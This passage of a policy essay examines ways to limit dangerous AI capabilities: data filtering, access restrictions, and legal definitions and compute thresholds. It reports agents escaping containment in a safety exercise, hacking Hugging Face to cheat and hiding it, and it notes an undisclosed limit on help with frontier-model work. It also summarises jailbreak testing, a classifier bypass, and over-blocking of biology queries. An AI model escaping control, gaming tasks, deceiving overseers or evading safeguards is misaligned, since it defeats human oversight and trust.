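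Protein design has developed in a similar way. In 2025 OpenAI used GPT-4b micro, a specialised model it had trained on protein data. In 2026 SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that one of OpenAI's general models could carry out protein-design workflows, and that it beat every previously tested model on three of four tests of biological knowledge. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Anthropic says Mythos 5, equipped with protein-design tools, matched or beat skilled human operators and produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 target proteins.

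None of this proves that filtering would fail in biology, because these models presumably learned from a great deal of biological literature, even if nobody trained them for these particular tasks. A better test would be to train a frontier model without virology and see whether it could still do the design work. O'Brien and colleagues could not run that test, because their models were small and they stopped training them once the unfiltered one scored 50% on WMDP-Bio. The evidence so far suggests that filtering limits what a model can recall more than what it can work out. Filtering should therefore protect best where a dangerous task depends on rare facts, but it may protect less as models improve at reasoning and at using scientific software.

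### Keeping the ability and restricting access

Anthropic leaves the dangerous abilities in the model underlying both Fable, its public product, and Mythos, its restricted one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes. According to Axios, OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

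Anthropic trains the public version to decline dangerous requests, and separate classifiers check what users ask and what the model produces. Older models answer flagged requests, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also keeps records of conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse that is visible only across many requests.

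Restricting access in this way has little effect on performance in other fields. On a test of long scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards were triggered. The effect was much larger in cybersecurity. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive tasks, with the safeguards set to block flagged requests outright, the model made no progress. That test did not include any attempts to get around the safeguards.

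People try to get past a model's safeguards with techniques called jailbreaks. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, although the British AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic says that preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

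Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower bypass, which led to the American export controls of June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. These are the company's own claims about its product, though it reports that American government testers also judged the safeguards very strong.

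### The costs of withholding

The classifiers cannot reliably distinguish defenders from attackers, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added after the Amazon report also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Two months later, it had consulted experts, rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, and retrained it. Biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Fable 5 still blocked queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the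 model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

A better classifier would not remove this problem entirely, because some legitimate research looks exactly like dangerous research. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also notes that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous project as ordinary research.

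This burden falls unevenly, which averages don't show. Most customers would hardly notice the safeguards in Fable 5, but a virologist could lose nearly all use of the model for work. Blocks are becoming less common. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

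The usual way to give access to people with a legitimate need is to vet them, but vetting takes time and excludes some of them. In August 2026 Anthropic was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models, and had only just enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences programme for Mythos-class models. An established laboratory can also prove what it does more easily than an independent researcher can. Developers currently make most of the decisions about who qualifies, but Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators set the access rules instead.

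A company can also withhold an ability without telling anyone. Fable 5 originally included hidden limits on how much it would help people develop frontier language models, so a user who got a poor answer could not know whether the model had failed or the company had intervened. The model's documentation, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, cites concern about speeding up AI development as a whole. Interconnects accepts the cyber and biology filters, which are visible to users when active, but calls the hidden limits damaging. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company later apologised and made them visible.

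Removing or withholding an ability improves safety less if a similar ability is available elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. The danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared, OpenAI's safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have needed more time.

### Why this cannot bind open-weight models

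Access controls work because the model runs on the developer's computers. According to Toh and Jain, this lets the developer monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. The classifiers are separate programs, and whoever runs the copy can leave them out. A downloaded copy keeps its refusal training, but Toh and Jain cite evidence that others can remove it for a few hundred dollars. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the modified versions that people make and share.

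Of the methods discussed here, filtering has the best evidence of lasting in an open-weight model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same research, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where the developer monitors how people use the model. But the developer of an open-weight model has to decide what to filter before release, and can't correct an oversight in copies already in circulation. Filtering also seems least promising for removing the ability to find software flaws, so the developer of a strong coding model can either publish it with that ability or not publish it at all.

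Keeping weights closed also sacrifices the benefits of open weights, which let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, audit them independently and avoid dependence on a few companies. Toh and Jain would keep these benefits for less capable systems and end public downloads only for frontier models. This would still restrict only the developers who had to comply. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones in 2025. If the gap is still about that size, one company's access controls give defenders perhaps a year at most before a similar ability is available without such controls.

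## Can a law define what it wants to limit?

Developers can keep a particular ability from particular customers, but a government that wanted to stop companies from building certain models would have to define those models in terms that companies and courts could apply. Existing proposals define them by how many things a model can do, whether it matches human abilities, whether it surpasses them, or what catastrophe it might cause.

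Five cases help to compare these definitions: a chess engine such as Stockfish; a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, such as AlphaFold; ChatGPT in 2023, running on GPT-4; a current frontier model such as Claude Fable 5.2; and a bundle of narrow tools. The bundle might contain a speech transcriber, a translator, a route planner and a program that writes database queries, with ordinary software passing work between them so that together they act as a general assistant.

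A definition is over-inclusive if it covers things the law has no reason to restrict, and under-inclusive if it misses things the law should cover. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, was over-inclusive. Its definition of AI covered software made with any technique on a list that included "statistical approaches" (Boine and Rolnick, 2023, *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*), so a spreadsheet that predicted students' weights from their heights could have counted. A law that covered only general-purpose models would be under-inclusive, because it could miss a specialised model trained to design viruses.

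Several entries in this table are judgements.

| Definition | Chess engine | Protein-structure model | 2023 chatbot | Current frontier model | Bundle of narrow tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One model that performs a wide range of tasks | No | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten areas | No | No | No | Unclear | Perhaps |
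| Matches people across a "broad range" of tasks | No | No | Arguable | Probably | Arguable |
| Outperforms everyone at essentially everything | No | No | No | No | No |
| Could cause human extinction | No | Not by itself | No, with hindsight | Disputed | Disputed |

### Breadth

The European Commission built its 2021 draft around a system's "intended purpose", the job its maker designed it to do. Boine and Rolnick point out that GPT-3, a language model with no such purpose, had already come out in June 2020. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT became popular.

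The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into many different products. It does not specify how many tasks are enough. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, suggests the vagueness is probably deliberate, to allow for rapid technical change.

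The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose is "not feasible". Their rule of thumb is that a model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds a set figure and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

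Judgement can then override the rule of thumb in either direction, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as "not an absolute rule". A chess model falls outside the definition however much compute its developer used, because it generates no language and does only one thing. The Commission also excludes models of weather and other physical systems, and would presumably exclude AlphaFold. A speech transcriber trained with ten times the threshold compute meets the rule of thumb, since it produces text, but the Commission still excludes it if transcription is all it does well. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

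This definition separates general models from narrow ones fairly well, but it does not distinguish the 2023 chatbot from today's frontier model. It is therefore a reasonable basis for light duties such as documentation but a poor one for a ban. The Act has a separate category for models with "systemic risk", defined by comparing their capabilities with those of the most advanced models.

A different gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI *system* doesn't cover the bundle. Such a system must be based on a general-purpose model, and the bundle contains none. The gap is probably small in practice, because developers normally use a language model to coordinate the tools, and that model would qualify. The gap could grow if developers had a legal reason to avoid using one.

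American states have had trouble with an earlier step, deciding what kind of AI a bill covers. Wang and colleagues describe a New York bill that defines AI by its ability to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, although its provisions on stolen model weights are clearly aimed at generative models. A New Mexico bill has the opposite problem. It covers systems that generate content, but it requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a loan-scoring program but very little sense for a chatbot.

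### Comparison with people

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly what a person can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure this. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it borrows its tests from the psychology of human intelligence. The tests cover ten equally weighted areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored a little under 60% in 2025.

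This is much more exact than "significant generality", but the total is a poor guide to danger. Both models scored about zero on storing long-term memories. A model could be better than any expert at chemistry and hacking but stay below 100% because it forgets everything between sessions. Lowering the line to 50% would have covered GPT-5, which the public was already using. AI models also have different strengths from people, as the benchmark comparisons above showed for visual puzzles and graduate science questions, so a model is unlikely to reach the human level in every area at about the same time. The bundle might score well, because the method scores each area separately and a developer could supply a tool for each.

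Under other definitions of AGI, the same systems can be classified differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so whether a system qualifies depends on the labour market. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, grades systems by skill and breadth. It lists Stockfish and AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and puts ChatGPT in the lowest grade of AGI, "emerging". A law that referred to AGI without choosing among these definitions might or might not have covered ChatGPT in 2023.

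The human standard also tends to change. Boine and Rolnick describe how people treat something machines can't do, such as winning at chess, as the mark of intelligence, then decide it never required intelligence once a machine does it. A court relying on the ordinary meaning of "human-level" could have the same difficulty.

A law could compare models with one another instead of with people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition never goes out of date, and it suits the paper's purpose of deciding whom to audit. But a law that used it to limit danger would stop covering a dangerous model once its rivals had improved enough. GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 and isn't one now, although its abilities have not changed.

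A 2023 open letter called for a pause on training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", and a draft U.S. Senate bill (2026) later quoted that phrase. The phrase identifies a specific model, but it gives no way to tell whether a model that codes better and writes worse than GPT-4 is more powerful.

### Superiority to people

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter published in October 2025, describes AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter.

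None of the five cases meets that description. It requires a system to outperform "all humans" at "essentially all" tasks, and even current frontier models are worse than people at some. A ban with this wording would not affect today's useful models, but it could apply too late, since a system might be beyond human control well before it was better than the best person at nearly everything.

Two American bills set lower thresholds. One, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, defines artificial superintelligence as AI with three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds people in most domains or tasks, and it can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. Requiring all three makes the definition less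 likely to cover too much, but a system that lacked one of them would not be covered. The third is also hard to rule out for any strong coding model, because the wording requires only a potential capacity and a plausible consequence.

This definition has little practical effect, because the bill bases its duties on training compute and uses superintelligence only to specify what the Department of Energy should study. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with extinction risk, praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously.

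*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill of September 2026, depends far more on its definition. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can easily be modified to do so. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a looser description from Senator Sanders' office, "AI systems that surpass human intelligence". The bill's definition also covers a model that equals people in many fields but does not surpass them.

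The definition also does not specify which people to use for comparison. In 2023 GPT-4 outscored most human candidates on a range of professional and academic exams, so a prosecutor could argue that even GPT-4 qualified. A frontier model that designs proteins, repairs software and summarises a hospital's records probably qualifies too. If the sponsors mean to ban only systems well beyond today's, this wording covers too much.

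*Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an account of a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, describes a way to regulate superintelligence without defining it. Tegmark would have regulators set safety standards for specific harms and require developers to show that their systems meet them. Regulators would still have to decide who must provide this evidence, since it would be absurd to require it for a chess engine. But covering too many systems would be a less serious mistake with a standard than with a ban, because a harmless developer would have to do some extra paperwork rather than give up its product.

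### When every AI system is "Super Intelligence"

The word "superintelligence" became less useful in September 2026, when President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art.

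Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. That statute, the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting "real or virtual environments". On a natural reading, even a chess engine qualifies, because it recommends moves on a virtual board. All five cases would then be Super Intelligence, so the term does not distinguish between them.

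The order has had little legal effect so far. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one. Both bills above contain their own definitions of "artificial superintelligence", so the order would not widen them. The confusion is mainly in public discussion and official documents. Giella found agencies using both terms on the same page, while California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to reserve the new term for models near or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Voters who hear that one part of the government promotes Super Intelligence while a senator wants to ban superintelligence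 could easily think the two terms mean the same thing.

### Defining AI by what it might cause

Some campaigners would ban AI that could lead to human extinction. This definition states exactly what they fear and requires no theory of intelligence. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 essay, argues that if extinction is what brings a system under the ban, nobody can establish that the ban applies until it is too late to enforce it.

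The objection is decisive against a ban on AI that *causes* extinction, but weaker against a ban on AI that *could* cause it, because law often punishes dangerous conduct before anyone gets hurt, as with drunk driving. But judges can rely on long experience of what drunk drivers do. They would have no comparable record for extinction, and expert witnesses would disagree widely. The alternative definition in the Sanders and Casar bill has this problem because it covers AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", an ability no laboratory can test.

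The lawyer proposes defining and banning the features that make the catastrophe possible, and holding developers liable for them whatever their intentions. As precedents, the essay cites European data protection law, which allows a company to be fined for inadequate security even if no one has broken in, and American export controls, which make it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, regardless of intent.

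The essay's main model is nuclear arms control, which uses measurable quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium, or a missile range of 300 km with a 500 kg payload. The comparison is looser than the essay suggests. Inspectors use the plutonium figure as a benchmark, but countries may hold more under supervision, and the missile figure comes from a voluntary arrangement between exporting countries. Still, an inspector can apply either figure without first deciding whether a weapon might end civilisation.

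### Do the dangerous features also describe useful systems?

The lawyer gives autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as examples of what a ban might name. These are sensible worries, because an AI that could do all three would be harder to shut down, but each term also describes something ordinary.

The capabilities a law might restrict are hard to separate from ordinary, useful ones. A program that starts extra copies of itself when a website gets busy is replicating, and cloud companies sell this as a service. An agent that rents computing power or takes payments for a business is acquiring resources. Any model that can write a convincing villain or negotiate a price can deceive. Autonomy, planning, coding and research skill are even harder to separate, because they are much of what customers pay for. Plutonium is easier to restrict because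 few people need it in quantities as large as 8 kg.

Adding the words "without authorisation" to a legal definition helps a great deal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. A security firm might pay for the same hacking skill, but the agents' conduct was alarming because it was unauthorised and deceptive.

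But a rule about unauthorised conduct restricts a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, and a developer may discover those tendencies only after the model has acted on them. Such a rule can also easily cover too much. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that answers in French after a user asks for English would qualify. This breadth does little harm in a bill that only collects data on such incidents, but it would make a ban unworkable.

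Some features may separate harmful from harmless uses better than these. The ability to help a novice produce a known pathogen has few harmless uses, although it overlaps with vaccine research. The remedy therefore looks more promising for specific weapons than for loss of control, where the worrying abilities are general.

### Vague standards and expert agencies

Laws often work with vague words. Courts decide whether a driver took "reasonable" care without a list of every careless act. Legislators can also set a broad aim and let specialists set the numbers. In the Clean Air Act, the US Congress required air-quality standards that protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", and the Environmental Protection Agency turned this into limits for individual pollutants.

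The lawyer answers that society can absorb a court's mistake over murder and manslaughter, but not a mistake over extinction. The lawyer adds that companies would exploit a fuzzy line, as multinationals do when they legally avoid most of their tax. But the tax example partly supports the other side, because tax codes contain many precise rules, and precise rules are the easiest to plan around. The 1994 US assault weapons ban listed particular models and features, and manufacturers responded by selling similar rifles without those features. A vague standard helps a regulator act against a company that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

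The EU combines a number with a standard, and this has been easy to adjust. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reports that the Commission raised the compute figure in its rule of thumb tenfold in the roughly three months between the draft and final guidelines. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would delegate less. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an "advanced" system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. That keeps the decision with elected politicians, but approval could take longer than developing a new generation of models. Congress would also have to grant any such power explicitly, because American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024.

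Vagueness is harder to defend in a criminal law, because American courts can strike down one that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. Sanders and Casar propose prison sentences of up to 20 years. Their bill would also create a federal agency to enforce the ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives its name as the Department of Artificial Intelligence. The agency could reduce the vagueness problem considerably by publishing clear tests before anyone faced prosecution.

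Delegation leaves open when the tests would take place. A drug company can make a new drug before asking permission to sell it, so the regulator has something to examine. A ban on *developing* a capability has to apply before the model exists, when neither the company nor the agency can test what it will be able to do. They would need a quantity they can calculate before training begins, and training compute is the obvious candidate.

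## Does training compute work as a stand-in for capability?

Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several reasons for using it in law. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the planned size of the model and its training data. The calculation costs little, and a company that rents out chips can check the result without learning how the model works. Using more compute also costs more, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms.

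The main reason to use training compute as a stand-in is that it has tracked general capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as training compute rises. Models with a lower loss tend to do better on many kinds of task.

### How to count it

For a language model, a standard approximation needs only two numbers:

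training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the network uses every weight in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, so the total is about six operations per weight per token.

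Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25. These are roughly the sizes of two open-weight Llama models that Meta released in 2024. Only the larger one exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older training chip, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 5,300 A100s would take ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed during training.

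Some models use only part of the network for each token, and then only the active parameters count toward training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, although DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out in December 2024.

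Lawmakers also have to decide which stages of training count. The explanatory notes to the EU's AI Act include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the scaling laws describe pretraining and because, when they wrote, later training usually added only about 1% to the total. They also note that many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and would have to recalculate the total each time if fine-tuning counted.

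### Which rules use 10^25 and which use 10^26

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 27 uses the same figure for an exemption. Most American rules use a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set that threshold in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill use the same number. The European Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23, as its rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose at all.

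There is no known change in what models can do at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is very uncertain how much risk comes with a given amount of compute, so a threshold may be low enough to cover harmless models or high enough to miss dangerous ones.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Training compute is an unstable stand-in for capability because the amount needed for a given capability falls each year. Developers keep finding better training methods and better data. Suppose the requirement falls threefold a year, which is within the range of twofold to sixfold that Bengio and colleagues take from a 2024 study. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^25 FLOP after about 2.1 years (log(10) / log(3)).

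More recent estimates put the rate of progress higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, one year of progress offsets the difference between the European and American compute thresholds.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to close a tenfold gap | Compute needed in two years for what takes 10^26 FLOP now |
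|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× (older assumption) | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year | 10^24 |
| 50× (high end of the interval) | 0.6 years | 4 × 10^22 |

The evidence for any particular rate is poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. Some of the statistical models also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any time, and Epoch AI says that correcting this could make one of its own estimates as much as nine times slower. Ho and colleagues compared individual models directly and got a median of about tenfold a year, but their estimates ran from twofold to 400-fold and they called the method quite unreliable. Still, even the slowest rate in the table is fast enough to cause problems for a number written into a statute,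 since the AI Act itself took about 3.3 years from first draft to entry into force.

A threshold may erode more slowly than these averages suggest if the savings go mainly to the biggest developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. The largest was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer that modern language models use. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, so that figure assumes the trend continues over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. If it does, a developer well below the threshold gains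 much less from the same methods than a developer above it.

Better data, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains amount to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. This slow rate fits the idea that large runs benefit most. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters more for small models, which have less room for material of little use. Anyone can also download these datasets, so developers that a threshold exempts can get the same reductions in compute.

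A fixed threshold goes out of date in the other direction too, because training runs keep growing. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, a pace that would take a developer from 10^25 to 10^26 in 1.4 years. The threshold then covers more and more models, including some that experience has shown to be fairly safe, while models below it gain the capability that worried lawmakers. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators could simultaneously have good reasons to lower a threshold and to raise it.

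### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can greatly reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. If a frontier developer could do as well, copying a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. DistilBERT is a small model from 2019 and far simpler than a chatbot, so this calculation only illustrates the risk.

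How much compute distillation saves depends partly on what is counted. The usual figure includes the training of the smaller "student" model but not that of the "teacher" model it learns from. The European notes would add the compute used to produce artificial training data, but training the teacher takes much more. A law that counted the teacher's training toward every student's total would cover a great many harmless models.

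Distillation also requires a stronger model to exist already, so it helps developers catch up but does little to help them reach a capability that no model has yet.

### Post-training and inference

Capability can rise without a matching change in pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. These appear to be scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If so, the gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

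The same thing happened over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration began roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

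A law can count the compute used in reinforcement learning, as the European notes do, but it can't count inference compute, which customers can increase after training to get more out of a model below the threshold. It is unclear how much of the recent gain comes from inference because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out, developers increased inference compute and reinforcement learning over the same few months. An index based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration, which may mean that some of the gain appears only when a model has time and tools.

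Regulators could also try to limit inference, but it is much harder to detect than training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Detection would be easier for abilities that require enormous amounts of inference, since few data centres could supply that much.

### Decentralised training and specialised models

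A developer can also split a training run among many sites. This doesn't change the total number of operations, so the model is still legally above the threshold, but a government may not notice. Barnett worries that someone could train a dangerous model across clusters of chips that are each small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, though a competent developer might hide the traffic. Decentralised training therefore makes compute thresholds harder to enforce without making compute a worse measure of capability.

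Training compute is linked to capability among general-purpose models, but a specialised model, such as one trained only on biological data, could be dangerous in its field with far less compute. Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler expect other rules to deal with some of the risky models that a general threshold misses.

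### Would pretraining loss be a better measure?

Loss has one clear advantage over compute: a better training method lowers loss even when compute stays the same. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure and published the company's own figures.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses those figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested before post-training on how well it predicted OpenAI code it had not trained on. Prediction error, or loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

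Loss can fall because methods improve or because a company trains bigger models, and a graph of loss over time can't separate the two, so this graph doesn't establish a sevenfold rise in training efficiency. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that both contributed. In gw's account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that was already available. gw presents this as the leading explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, part of the sudden improvement came from more compute, and the case for compute thresholds is stronger than the graph suggests. If the improvement came mostly from better methods, a fixed threshold lost much of its usefulness in 2026 alone. Settling the question would require knowing each model's training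 compute.

The figures may also be less comparable than they look. Mowshowitz says a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have distorted them, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

Using pretraining loss as the legal measure would fix one weakness of compute and leave others. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. GPT-4o and o3 would have scored about the same. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Mowshowitz adds that companies' scores are hard to compare when they use different data and different ways of dividing text into tokens. Before training,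 a developer can calculate a model's planned compute exactly but can only forecast its loss.

### Harm from small models

The obvious response to this erosion is for governments to lower the threshold at which controls on computing power apply. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines what would happen if they did.

Puri first collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated how much computing power an attacker would need for several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes. The scale of each campaign was based on a real case, such as the 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts in a campaign around the Brexit referendum. Puri broke the campaigns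 into individual texts, images and audio clips, measured what each took to generate on an older Nvidia chip, and ran simulations that varied details such as post length or image resolution.

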